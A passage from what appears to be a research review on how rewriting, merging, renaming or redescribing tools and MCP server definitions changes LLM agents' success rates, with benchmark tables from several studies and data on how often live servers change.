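| Merge | Combines several tools into one, with an argument that selects the function |
| Split | Turns one tool into several, according to the value of an argument |
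| Nest | Puts a tool's arguments inside one object |
| Rename | Adds a prefix to a tool's name or replaces the name with a code |
| Strip descriptions | Removes the descriptions of the tool and its parameters |
| Reorder arguments | Lists the parameters in a different order |
| Transaction | Makes the agent open a transaction, write each argument in a separate call and commit |
| Reference resolution | Makes the agent exchange a value such as "upstairs" for a code before using it |
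| Schema discovery | Hides the functions until the agent asks for a list of them |

Most operators have several versions, so with the original tools there are 32 schemas in all. Suppose a user wants the upstairs heating at 21 degrees. These are the calls the model has to write with the original tools and with three of the rewrites:

```
Original
  set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)

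Merge
  execute(operation="set_thermostat",
          set_thermostat::zone="upstairs",
          set_thermostat::mode="heat",
          set_thermostat::temperature=21)

Split
  set_thermostat_mode_heat(zone="upstairs", temperature=21)

Transaction
  begin_set_thermostat()        (returns a code, here "t1")
  set_set_thermostat_zone(txn_id="t1", zone="upstairs")
  set_set_thermostat_mode(txn_id="t1", mode="heat")
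  set_set_thermostat_temperature(txn_id="t1", temperature=21)
  commit_set_thermostat(txn_id="t1")
```

The merged call is only a little longer than the original, but its schema is much larger. `execute` replaces all 13 heating tools and has optional fields for all their arguments. Fully merged tools have 34 fields on average.

The software checks that calls translate back to the original actions. It also runs the correct solution to a task under each new schema and confirms that the environment ends in the same state. About 50,000 such checks found three programming errors before the researchers tested any models, and none afterwards.

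### The tasks and the models

Each of the 2,748 tasks is a single user message. Of these, 585 need one call, 1,747 need several independent calls and 416 need a chain of calls in which later calls depend on earlier ones. The messages have a median length of 80 words and include remarks that call for no action, so the model has to work out what the user wants.

The agent succeeds only if its actions exactly match the correct ones, but if a call doesn't fit the schema, the environment returns an error and the agent can try again.

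Nine open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters attempted every task with each of the 32 schemas. In September 2026, two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted every task with 13 of the schemas. The closed models ran only once, and neither was among the strongest models that autumn.

### Merging does more harm than splitting

Across all combinations of models and schemas, success ranged from 0% to 97%. Splitting tools usually lowered success only slightly, even when it produced more than ten times as many tools. The paper reports that merging all the tools in a domain into one lowered success by a median of 19 points, but the individual losses in its appendix have a median of 17.

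The models differ widely, which the average does not show. The table gives each open model's success rate with the original tools, then the change in percentage points for three versions of the merged tool. The flat version is the one in the thermostat example. The nested version puts all the arguments in a single object. The union version has a separate object for each function, and the model fills in one of them.

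| Model | Original tools | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | −22 | −41 | −39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | −1 | −33 | −22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | −70 | −73 | −74 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | −1 | −64 | −2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83% | −4 | −61 | −6 |

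Gemma failed every task with the flat version but lost only 3 points with the union version, while Qwen3-30B-A3B lost 70 points or more with all three versions. The two Qwen3.5 models, the newest open ones, did well with two versions and badly with the third. No merged format was therefore safe for all nine models, and a model's size didn't predict how many points it would lose.

Which functions share a tool also matters. In one test, the researchers merged all 168 functions into 12 tools, either by domain or at random. Success was 6 to 46 points higher with domain grouping for seven of eight models. The names of the merged tools mattered much less. Switching between domain names and neutral ones such as `group_01` changed success by at most 10 points.

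Rewrites that spread one action over several calls were the hardest for most of the open models. Qwen3-4B's success fell from 77% to 28% with the transaction rewrite and to 7% with the schema discovery rewrite. The Qwen3.5 models handled both. Reference resolution had little negative effect on models that made the extra call, and some succeeded more often with it than with the original tools.

Success varied by 32 points between schemas for both closed models. Both did worst on schemas that listed functions from all 12 domains at once, either as 168 tools with prefixed names or as 12 merged tools. In the main test of the original tools, the model was given only the 13 to 18 tools of one domain. Qwen3-4B scored 70% with all 168 prefixed names and 71% with the same list without prefixes, so the longer list lowered its score, not the renaming.

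### Renaming, missing descriptions and reordered parameters

The rewrites most like ordinary edits were removing descriptions, reordering parameters and nesting arguments. In the simulated environment, each changed success by at most 4 points for all nine open models. Some of these changes were improvements. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gained 1.3 points without descriptions but lost 2.4 with reordered parameters. Opaque tool names lowered success by more than 3 points only for this model (see the previous section).

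Most models chose tools with separate parameters more often in the choice experiments, but in these tests they had no alternative to the nested tool.

These edits are easy to handle in this environment because the tools have clear names, every argument is required, and about two thirds of the arguments come with a list of permitted values. For example, a model can infer how to call `set_thermostat` without a description if the schema lists "heat" and "cool" as possible modes.

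The researchers also tested two of the models on existing benchmarks: the multi-turn part of BFCL; AutomationBench, which uses tools from the automation service Zapier; and MCP-Atlas, which uses MCP servers. The scores below are out of 100, and the changes are in points.

| Rewrite | Qwen3.5-27B: BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas | Qwen3-4B: BFCL | AutomationBench | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
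| None (original score) | 73 | 53 | 54 | 33 | 17 | 17 |
| No descriptions | −23 | −11 | −7 | −10 | −8 | −7 |
| Prefixed names | −5 | −2 | −5 | −23 | −1 | −5 |
| Reordered parameters | −1 | −1 | −5 | −1 | 0 | −5 |
| Nested arguments | −4 | −1 | −9 | −5 | −6 | −3 |
| All tools merged | −67 | −44 | −26 | −33 | −17 | −14 |

Missing descriptions did much more harm in these tests, especially on BFCL, whose tools depend on them. Reordering parameters still had little effect. MCP-Atlas contributed only 89 tasks, so the smaller differences on it could be due to chance.

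Qwen3.5-27B lost 67 points on BFCL when the researchers merged all the tools, but only 1 in the simulated environment. This may be partly because the benchmark runs dropped invalid calls without telling the model, so it could not correct them. The benchmark figures probably overstate the loss for an agent that receives error messages, as the MCP specification intends.

### Failures with and without an error

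Liu and colleagues used automatic rules to sort the failed tasks into seven types. Four types leave a visible sign, such as a rejected call or an agent that never finishes. In the other three, the task ends with the wrong result and no such sign.

| Type of failure | What happens | Visible sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Endless loop | The agent retries or asks questions until it reaches the turn limit | Yes |
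| Broken transaction | The agent writes to a transaction it never opened, for example, or never commits one | Yes |
| Rejected and stuck | The agent makes a call that the schema doesn't allow and can't recover | Yes |
| Wrong group | The agent looks for a function in the wrong merged tool | Yes |
| Too few actions | The agent skips part of the task | No |
| Too many actions | The agent repeats an action or adds one | No |
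| Wrong values | The agent takes the right actions with a wrong argument | No |

The type of failure depended largely on the schema. With fully merged tools, agents mostly got stuck after rejected calls, while the transaction schema led to broken transactions. Schema discovery mostly led to wrong values, which an operator watching for errors would miss. Among the models, Qwen2.5-7B tended to take too many actions under almost every schema, and Gemma looped whenever it had to use a merged tool.

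The automatic labels are accurate enough to compare schemas, but not to diagnose a single failure. Three language models labelled a sample of 150 failures without access to the automatic labels, and at least two of them agreed in 88% of cases. For the five failure types the models could identify from the information they were given, the majority label matched the automatic one 77% of the time.

#### The right action in the wrong form

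In many of the rejected calls, the model chose the right action but wrote the call in the wrong form. For example, it called `set_thermostat` when the tool list contained only `execute`. To measure how often this happened, the researchers compared normal scoring with scoring in which the environment carried out such calls instead of rejecting them.

With fully merged tools, this raised success by 69 points for Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 38 for Qwen3-4B, nearly all of what each had lost. Both models had usually chosen the right function but written its name where the tool's name should have been. The two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma almost never made this error, so Gemma's total failure with the same tools had another cause.

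A host can prevent some of these failures by forcing the model's first call to fit the schema, much as OpenAI's strict mode does for arguments. This constraint raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success with fully merged tools from 7% to 74% and Gemma's from 0% to 50%, but lowered the small Qwen3.5-4B's by 12 points. For Qwen3-4B, it helped with the fully merged schema but few others. A one-sentence explanation of how to call the tools raised Qwen3-4B's success by 28 points with the merged tool and 45 with schema discovery, but only 6 with the transaction.

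### Finding out which schema is hard

A developer choosing between several schemas would like to know which ones a model will struggle with, without running thousands of tasks on each. Liu and colleagues tried to predict how the schemas would rank and scored each prediction by its rank correlation with the full results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The first two methods tried use no real tasks. One gave the model 36 simple instructions derived from the schema and counted how often it followed the calling rules. The other measured the probability the model assigned to the correct calls. Their correlations were only 0.57 and 0.52. Using 36 of the actual tasks gave a correlation of 0.72, which rose to 0.81 with 100 tasks and 0.92 with 800.

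The simple instruction tests did not predict task success well, because a model can follow a rule on one call and break it during a longer task. Six of the seven older models obeyed the schema discovery rules in at least 67% of the simple tests but solved 3% to 29% of the tasks. Qwen2.5-32B almost never passed the simple transaction test, yet it solved 77% of the tasks with the transaction schema.

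Detecting the effect of a small edit takes more tasks than ranking schemas whose success rates differ by tens of percentage points. If a model succeeds on 77% of tasks, its measured success rate on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, which is as large as the biggest effect of removing descriptions in the simulated environment. Running the same tasks before and after an edit would reduce the noise, but an operator might still need several hundred tasks to measure a loss that small.

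### Training on rewritten schemas

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the domains. They used either reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on examples of correct calls, with either the original schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas, including the original, fully merged, transaction and schema discovery versions. The table gives the change in success in percentage points.

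| Schema | Untrained | Fine-tuning, original only | Fine-tuning, mixture | Reinforcement, original only | Reinforcement, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| Fully merged | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |
| One merged tool per domain | 66% | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| No descriptions | 78% | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |

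Training on the original schema alone barely improved success on the hard schemas, so more practice with tools isn't enough. Fine-tuning on the mixture of schemas improved success on the hard ones but lowered it somewhat on those the model already handled well. The size of this drop was unpredictable, since success with the original tools ranged from 42% to 84% across training runs that differed only in random seed. Reinforcement learning gave larger gains without this drop.

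Success with schema discovery depended on two details of the reinforcement learning. In runs with a slightly different mixture, a small penalty for drifting from the original model cut success from 75% to 25%. After training on the transaction alone, the model reached 49% if the environment had rejected its invalid calls during training, but less than 10% if the environment had carried them out.

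Liu and colleagues conclude that training fixes failures on a schema only if that schema appears in the training data. A separate fine-tuning test mostly supports this conclusion. Success rose by 14.6 points on the kinds of change used in training and by 8.8 on new combinations of them, but fell by 2.4 on new kinds of merging and splitting. On existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning on the mixture raised scores by only 3 points for rewrites used in training and 0.3 for others.

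Still, some of their own runs contradict the strict version of this claim. Fine-tuning on the transaction alone raised success with fully merged tools from 37% to 75%, and with schema discovery from 7% to 35%. Training on one schema can therefore improve success with others, but nobody could have relied on this in advance, so an operator would still have to test a new format even with a model trained on many others.

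### Changing the names to suit the model

A developer can change the tool definitions to suit the model instead of training the model. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) gave tools and parameters names that small models already tended to produce. They had noticed that these models often call plausibly named tools that aren't in the list, and suspected that the names came from the models' training data.

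Their method, PA-Tool, gives the model a description of a tool or parameter and asks it to invent a name, 32 times. It then counts how many of the other candidates lie close to each name *s*:

φ(sᵢ) = number of other candidates sⱼ with edit distance d(sᵢ, sⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × L

The edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and L is the length of the longest candidate. If the longest candidate has 15 characters, names within three changes of each other count as close. The candidate with the most close names becomes the tool's new name, and software translates calls back to the original names. For a tool called `DietTool`, the method chose `diet_insights`.

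They tested the new names on RoTBench, this time without its misspelled and swapped names, and on MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools. The table gives the percentage of correct tool choices before and after the renaming.

| Model | RoTBench | MetaTool, similar tools | MetaTool, several tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4 → 18.1 | 48.7 → 50.0 | 75.1 → 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 → 55.2 | 59.6 → 64.1 | 78.3 → 84.9 |
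| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 → 62.9 | 55.0 → 65.7 | 79.1 → 80.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 → 68.6 | 61.5 → 70.4 | 78.7 → 88.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2 → 74.3 | 80.4 → 79.9 | 82.9 → 81.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.1 → 82.9 | 79.6 → 80.5 | 72.2 → 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.9 → 84.8 | 70.0 → 72.6 | 77.3 → 78.5 |

Llama-3.2-3B gained the most, 17 points, on requests that no listed tool could serve. Larger models usually gained less, though GPT-4.1 mini was an exception, gaining 12 points on requests for several tools. Differences of a few points on RoTBench could again be due to chance.

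For Llama-3.1-8B on MetaTool, the new names reduced calls to invented tools by 80% and choices of a similar but wrong tool by 24%. In a simulated shop where the model had to complete whole customer requests, calls to invented tools fell only from 115 to 98, and the model's success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

#### Familiar or simply clearer?

Lee and colleagues attribute the gains to familiarity, which they measure by how tightly a model's suggested names cluster. To test this measure, they trained models on the tool definitions, and the suggested names clustered more tightly. (In BiasBusters, further training on text about one provider's tool likewise made a model call that tool more often.) The tighter clustering supports the measure, but doesn't show that familiarity caused the better tool choices.

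The new names may just have been clearer. Three people with software development experience compared them with the originals without knowing which was which. They preferred the new name in about half of their judgements and the original in 10%. For example, PA-Tool renamed a tool that turns text into decorative characters from `Figlet` to `ascii_converter`, which almost anyone would find clearer. Names written by two software engineers also worked about as well as PA-Tool's on several of the tests. When choosing between similar tools, Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.3% with the engineers' names and 70.4% with PA-Tool's.

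On a sample of MetaTool requests that needed several tools, renaming raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 79.8% to 89.9%, while fine-tuning on about 2,500 examples raised it to 82.8%. Fine-tuning did slightly better than renaming when the model had to choose a tool to suit the user's circumstances. In some cases, forcing the model to output a valid tool name helped more than renaming. On RoTBench, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 49.5% to 78.1%, while renaming raised it to 55.2%.

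### What a provider's small edit has in common with these rewrites

The most extreme losses came from requiring agents to open and commit a transaction to set a thermostat, a change few providers would make, so they are a poor guide to the effects of routine maintenance. Merging tools is a more realistic change. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) replaced six tools for reading pull requests with a single `pull_request_read`, whose `method` argument selects what to fetch. Two weeks later, GitHub (2025) did the same for its tools for reviews, issues and sub-issues. It expected the mergers to make "AI reasoning clearer".

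In the test closest to GitHub's change, Liu and colleagues merged groups of related functions, leaving about half as many tools. With the flat format, six of the seven older models lost 5 to 20 points and Gemma lost 76, but the two Qwen3.5 models lost only 1 point each. GitHub's expectation may therefore hold for some models but not others. The test also started from a short list, so it barely measures what may be the main benefit of merging, shortening a very long list.

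Partially merging tools can do more harm than merging them fully. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 75% of tasks with the original tools and 71% with each domain's tools fully merged, but only 42% when one merged tool was offered alongside unmerged ones. The partial mergers also changed the number and grouping of the tools, so the mixture may not be the only cause of the drop. A provider that merges its tools in stages could have such a mixture partway through.

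Coding agents seem to cope better with a different interface. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six sets of tools for repairing software, with three models each making ten attempts at each of 65 problems. Each model's overall success rate was similar with all six sets. But four of the five alternatives to a general command line only added tools to it, so the agent could still use the command line for everything, and the fifth let the agent write Python instead. An agent that loses its only email tool when tools are merged has no such fallback.

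Smaller edits seem to do little harm, but the evidence is incomplete. Reordering parameters did almost no harm in any of Liu and colleagues' tests, and removing descriptions mattered mainly where the tools depended on them. But they renamed only tools, not parameters, so they never tested an edit like `to` becoming `recipient_id`. They also removed descriptions without rewording any. Lee and colleagues did rename parameters, but to improve them. If their results also hold in reverse, a provider who replaced clear names with obscure ones could lower a small model's accuracy by around 10 points, and that of most larger models by less.

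Changing an agent's tools can also change how it works without changing its average success. When Xu and colleagues gave the small Qwen3Coder-30B separate tools for searching, viewing and editing files, the chance that it would solve the same problem in all nine attempts rose from 2% to 9.4%. Agents that could write Python succeeded about as often as those using the command line, but took 42% fewer steps and used 56% fewer tokens.

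## Studies of descriptions rewritten to help the agent

Lee and colleagues renamed tools to help small models, and other researchers have rewritten descriptions for the same purpose. They leave the tool unchanged and make its description fuller or more exact, as a careful provider might when maintaining it. These edits usually help, but the size of the benefit varies widely by model and task, and some edits make an agent perform worse.

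### What descriptions leave out

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, scored the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. ("Smell" is software engineers' word for a sign of likely trouble that isn't itself an error.) From Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, including tutorials, blog posts and research papers, they drew up six components of a good description:

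- purpose, or what the tool does
- guidelines on when and how to use it
- limitations, such as cases where it fails
- an explanation of each parameter
- enough length, meaning at least three or four sentences
- examples of correct use

Three language models scored each component from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a defect. The tool `airbnb_search`, for example, got 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, so its purpose counted as unclear.

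By this measure, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. About 90% did not adequately state the tool's limitations, and nearly as many lacked adequate guidelines for using it. 84% explained their parameters poorly, and 56% had an unclear purpose. Official servers, from companies such as GitHub and PayPal, did not score significantly better than community ones. PayPal's description of its invoice tool was just "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

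These figures measure how far descriptions fall short of a template, not how often they mislead a model. The description "Send a new email." would presumably score badly too, but a model can still use the tool when its parameters are `to`, `subject` and `body`.

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Peiran Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for errors as well as gaps. They had GPT-4o mini compare descriptions with the code behind them across 10,831 MCP servers. It flagged 3,449 cases where the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning and 3,093 where it didn't say what the tool returns. These counts are rough because they rely on one small model's judgement, but they suggest that many providers have mistakes to correct. A correct description can also become wrong when the code changes.

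### Whole tasks with fuller descriptions

Hasan and colleagues tested whether better descriptions help agents by rewriting those in MCP-Universe, a benchmark with 202 tools on 18 servers. GPT-4.1 mini first expanded each description to cover the missing components. The researchers then tried the tools through Claude Desktop, aiming for at least one successful call and one failure per tool. They learned, for example, that a tool for historical share prices returns nothing if the start and end dates are the same. GPT-4.1 mini then used records of these calls to add examples and limitations to the descriptions.

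The new descriptions scored close to 5 on every component, but these scores are weak evidence of their quality because GPT-4.1 mini wrote the descriptions to fit the scoring scheme and was also one of the three judges. A better test is whether agents completed more of the benchmark's 231 tasks, which cover six domains, including finance, navigation and web search. A task counts as completed only if the agent passes all of its automatic checks.

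| Model | Success, original → fuller | Average steps, original → fuller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The paper's headline figure is a median gain of 5.85 percentage points across the four models. The paper also reports a median increase of 67% in steps. Steps rose by 54% to 102% for three models and fell by 26% for the fourth. More steps mean more calls to the model, and the longer descriptions add to the text it processes.

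Hasan and colleagues tested both the old and the new descriptions themselves only with Qwen3-Next. For the other three models, they took the original scores from an earlier study because rerunning the benchmark would have cost too much. Qwen3-Next solved 49 tasks with the new descriptions and 36 with the old ones, a statistically significant difference, and it needed fewer steps. Because it can process less text at once, the researchers gave it only each tool's purpose, guidelines and limitations. The best-controlled comparison therefore shows a moderate gain from moderately fuller descriptions. The evidence that fuller descriptions increase the number of steps is weaker, because it compares runs from two separate studies.

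#### What counts as a case

Hasan and colleagues also report that performance fell in 16.67% of cases, where a case is one model in one domain. Of the 24 cases, success rose in 13, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 6, and one run failed.

Each domain has only 19 to 55 tasks, and the reported percentages imply that Qwen3-Coder solved just one task fewer in each of 3D design, browser automation and web search. The only other fall was GLM-4.5's in web search, from 15 solved tasks to 10. For both models, the new web search runs also used a different search server from the original runs, which may explain the two web search falls.

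These data therefore don't establish that fuller descriptions do harm in one case out of six. Some of the gains were also only one task, but in finance all four models improved, each solving 6 to 13 more of the 40 tasks.

### The same components help in one domain and not in another

Hasan and colleagues then tested shorter versions of the new descriptions in five of the cases. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

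| Description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Navigation, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| All components | 57.5 | 31.0 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| All except examples | 55.0 | 26.7 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 15.8 | 12.7 |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5 | 24.5 | 18.2 | 21.1 | 16.4 |
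| Purpose and examples | 62.5 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| Purpose and parameters | 40.0 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 15.8 | 18.2 |

No version of the descriptions was best in every domain. Cutting the full description down to its purpose and guidelines raised GPT-4.1's success rate by 10 percentage points in finance but lowered it by 11 in navigation. These are differences of four and five tasks, so either could be due to chance.

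The wording of the share-price tool suggests why the shorter version may have done better in finance. Its guidelines included an instruction to set the end date a day later than expected, because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. A model needs this information to write a correct call. But the limitations included the remark that some "contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability", which reads like a working note that GPT-4.1 mini left in the text. A rewrite can add both useful and unhelpful sentences, and the overall success rate measures only their combined effect.

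A small change in the overall success rate can also hide many changes in individual tasks. Hasan and colleagues compared the full descriptions with the best shorter version in each of the five cases, 192 tasks in all. The agent solved 46 tasks with both versions, 11 with only the full one, and 15 with only the shorter one. Switching from the full version to the shorter one therefore added just four successes but changed the outcome of 26 tasks. Some of those 26 outcomes might also have differed between two runs with the same text, and the comparison doesn't measure how many.

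Removing only the examples made no statistically significant difference in any of the five cases. Each case has so few tasks that a modest effect could go undetected.

### One improved server among five

In these benchmark runs, every tool got a new description. A real provider edits only its own descriptions, and its tools may have competitors. Wang and colleagues tested this situation with ten groups of five real MCP servers. The servers in each group offered the same kind of service, such as file access, calendars or databases. The researchers improved one server's description in each group and left the other four unchanged. The improved description corrected errors, stated what the server does and when to use it, and covered inputs, outputs and side effects. It was about as long as the original.

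GPT-4o mini chose the improved server for 72% of 1,000 requests. The figure ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file access.

Wang and colleagues compared the 72% with an even split of 20%, not with how often the model chose the server before the edit. Some of the improved servers may already have been favourites, like those in BiasBusters. The researchers also don't mention rotating the order of the servers, and position alone can produce shares this large. They replaced the tools' names with random identifiers, so the model had to rely more on descriptions than it normally would. The result is therefore good evidence that an honest improvement attracts calls, but 72% is a poor estimate of how many it attracts.

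If the shares started out even, the other four servers fell from 20% each to an average of 7% without any change to their own text. The model chose the improved server about ten times as often as the average rival, which is close to the effect of stacked praise. All five servers could do the job. But an operator who had tested an agent with one of the other four would now have an agent that mostly calls a different server, even though the improved server's provider only meant to write better documentation.

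Which kind of improvement to a description helped most also depended on how detailed the user's request was. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues varied one quality of the description at a time and used requests ranging from "Read file." to a full explanation with a path and a reason.

| Quality of the description | Gain in selection, brief requests | Gain, detailed requests |
|---|---|---|
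| Clear purpose and conditions for use | 14.2 points | 9.5 points |
| Accuracy | 6.3 | 10.0 |
| Complete information | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Conciseness | 0.8 (not significant) | 2.0 |

A provider who adds missing details about a tool's inputs and outputs may gain few calls when users write short requests and more when they write long ones.

### A model trained to rewrite descriptions

Hasan and colleagues had to run each tool to learn how it fails, which is slow and sometimes unsafe or impossible. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to improve a description without running the tool. They call it Trace-Free+. A trace is a record of an agent's calls and their results.

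One example is a tool with the description "Fetches the year a particular scientific work was published." A user asks about Newton's law of universal gravitation, and the agent enters "Law of Universal Gravitation" in the parameter `work_title`. This is a reasonable reading of the parameter's name, but the tool needs the title of a publication. When the description says the tool requires the "full title", the agent enters *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and the call succeeds. The two added words change the value the agent passes but not which tool it picks.

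To create training data, the researchers took 991 tools from a collection of real web services and generated 2,189 requests, each designed to need several tools. An agent attempted the requests, and the researchers kept traces of its successes and failures. A language model then rewrote each description, first following general guidelines that the researchers had developed from Anthropic's published advice. It then added rules drawn from the agent's failures, such as the formats a parameter accepts.

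Qwen3-4B was trained to produce these rewritten descriptions. In the first phase, 90% of the examples included a summary of the traces, so the model could learn to write useful warnings based on failures. In the second phase, only 10% did, so the model usually had to predict the same warnings from the original description and the parameter schema. The trained model rewrites a new tool's description without using traces.

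#### Results on new tools

Guo and colleagues tested the rewritten descriptions with GPT-4.1 as the agent, on tools that were not in Trace-Free+'s training data. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the agent got every step right.

| Test | Original | Guidelines only | Trace-Free+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5 | 41.5 | 44.6 |
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2 | 61.6 | 60.7 |
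| RestBench, film database | 49.5 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| RestBench, Spotify | 34.9 | 45.7 | 49.3 |

Both kinds of rewrite helped little on single-step requests, where the guidelines alone did slightly better than Trace-Free+. Both helped much more on requests that needed several steps, because one wrong value makes the whole request fail. These scores don't measure complete runs of an agent, because after each step the researchers ran the correct tool, whatever the agent had chosen, so that an early mistake wouldn't affect later steps.

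In another experiment, the researchers did not correct the agent's choices and added up to 150 tools to the list. On average, Trace-Free+ raised the share of multi-step requests solved by 61% compared with the original descriptions, and the drop in success as the list grew was 29% smaller. Both figures are relative. If an agent solved 20% of requests with the original descriptions, a 61% gain would bring it to about 32%. About 90% of the added tools were random ones from other categories, so the experiment is better evidence about long lists than about lists with many similar tools.

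Stronger models with short tool lists gained less from the new descriptions. On BFCL, where a request comes with only 1.5 to 3 tools on average, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 2.4.

#### Warnings that may be false

Because Trace-Free+ never runs the tool, some of what it writes is guesswork. One tool rates how walkable a place is. Its original description included a line about "movie, series, episode", apparently copied from another service, which Trace-Free+ replaced with plausible output formats. Trace-Free+ also wrote that latitude must lie between −90 and 90, which is safe to infer. But the original description specified a "URL encoded address", with spaces and symbols turned into codes, and Trace-Free+ wrote that the address must not be encoded, which may be right but which it had no way to check.

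Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may invent limits that a service doesn't enforce, but they haven't measured how often. An invented limit could lead an agent to avoid a tool that would have worked or to change a value that was already correct. The average gains show that the useful additions outweighed any such errors in these tests, but an agent that mainly uses one tool with a badly rewritten description could still do worse.

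### Testing a description on the models that will read it

In its September 2025 guide *Writing effective tools for agents — with agents*, Anthropic advises developers to engineer tool descriptions as they would a prompt and to measure the results on a set of test tasks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can then revise the tools to improve their scores. An unofficial summary, *writing tools for agents*, reports that tools revised this way did better on held-out tasks than tools written by experts. That result is Anthropic's own, and the summary gives no figures.

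Anthropic also limits the number of tools in Claude Code. According to its *Seeing like an agent*, Claude Code has about 20, and the bar for adding another is high because it gives the model "one more option to think about". Many agents will have far more tools, though, and Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes features meant for hundreds or thousands.

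The "guidelines only" column in the table above is the closest to an independent test of Anthropic's advice on descriptions, although Guo and colleagues refined the guidelines by checking how well agents performed with them. Scores rose on all four tests, by 2 to 11 points.

EasyTool, a method for making tool documentation shorter and more uniform, had mixed results. Its developers designed its prompts for older models such as ChatGPT and Vicuna-30B. When Guo and colleagues used it with GPT-4.1, the agent did worse on StableToolBench than with the original descriptions, which they attribute to the age of the prompts. But on RestBench, the same agent did better with EasyTool than with the original descriptions, by 3 points on the film database and 8 on Spotify, so the effect must also depend on the tools or the requests.

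This makes Anthropic's advice to test every tool harder to follow for the provider of a public MCP server than for Anthropic. Anthropic can test Claude Code's descriptions on Claude, but the provider doesn't know which models will read its descriptions, what users will ask for or which other tools will be in the list. The provider can test an edit on one or two models with its own requests and find a clear improvement, but the edit is still untested for agents that run other models on other tasks, even if the new description is accurate.

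## Records of live tool servers changing, and agents re-run on the changed versions

Researchers invented most of the edits in the tests so far, so those tests can't show how often providers change their tools or what they change. The release histories of real servers are better evidence of both. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied such histories and then ran agents on altered versions of real servers. Most models did worse on the altered versions, but the researchers had written the tasks for the unaltered ones, which makes the lower scores hard to interpret.

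### How often tool definitions change

Liu, Hu and colleagues collected 515 MCP servers from npm, a public store of JavaScript packages that keeps old releases. The servers had 9,273 versions in total, an average of 18 each. By the latest versions, providers had modified 32.5% of the servers' original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

These shares cover each server's whole history on npm, so they aren't rates per month or year. The researchers started with 1,461 packages and kept only those they could still run, which may have excluded many poorly maintained servers.

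The most common changes on npm were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. Newer versions also tended to have more tools, more parameters and longer descriptions. On Smithery, a platform that hosts remote servers, providers more often rewrote field descriptions or added optional parameters. The researchers suggest this is because providers avoid larger changes that could interrupt a live service.

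Some remote servers also stop working altogether, which is a bigger problem for an agent than a reworded description. The researchers tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

Some servers change far more than others. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) compared successive releases of 39 servers from January 2025 to September 2026. They found 109 changes to the definitions of existing tools in 337 comparisons of official reference servers, and 1,895 in 228 comparisons of popular third-party servers, or about eight per comparison. They did not pick the servers at random and don't present their figures as rates for MCP as a whole.

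### What the public registry records

MCP's official registry is a public catalogue that people use to find and install servers. Each entry contains the server's short description, the packages to install and the addresses of any remote versions, but no tool definitions. An email server's entry might include the description "Send and search email", while the server itself supplies the definition of `send_email`. A provider can change either text without changing the other.

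For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, eleven months after its earliest records. Of the registry's 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one published version. Kraishan compared each version with the next, which gave 37,160 transitions.

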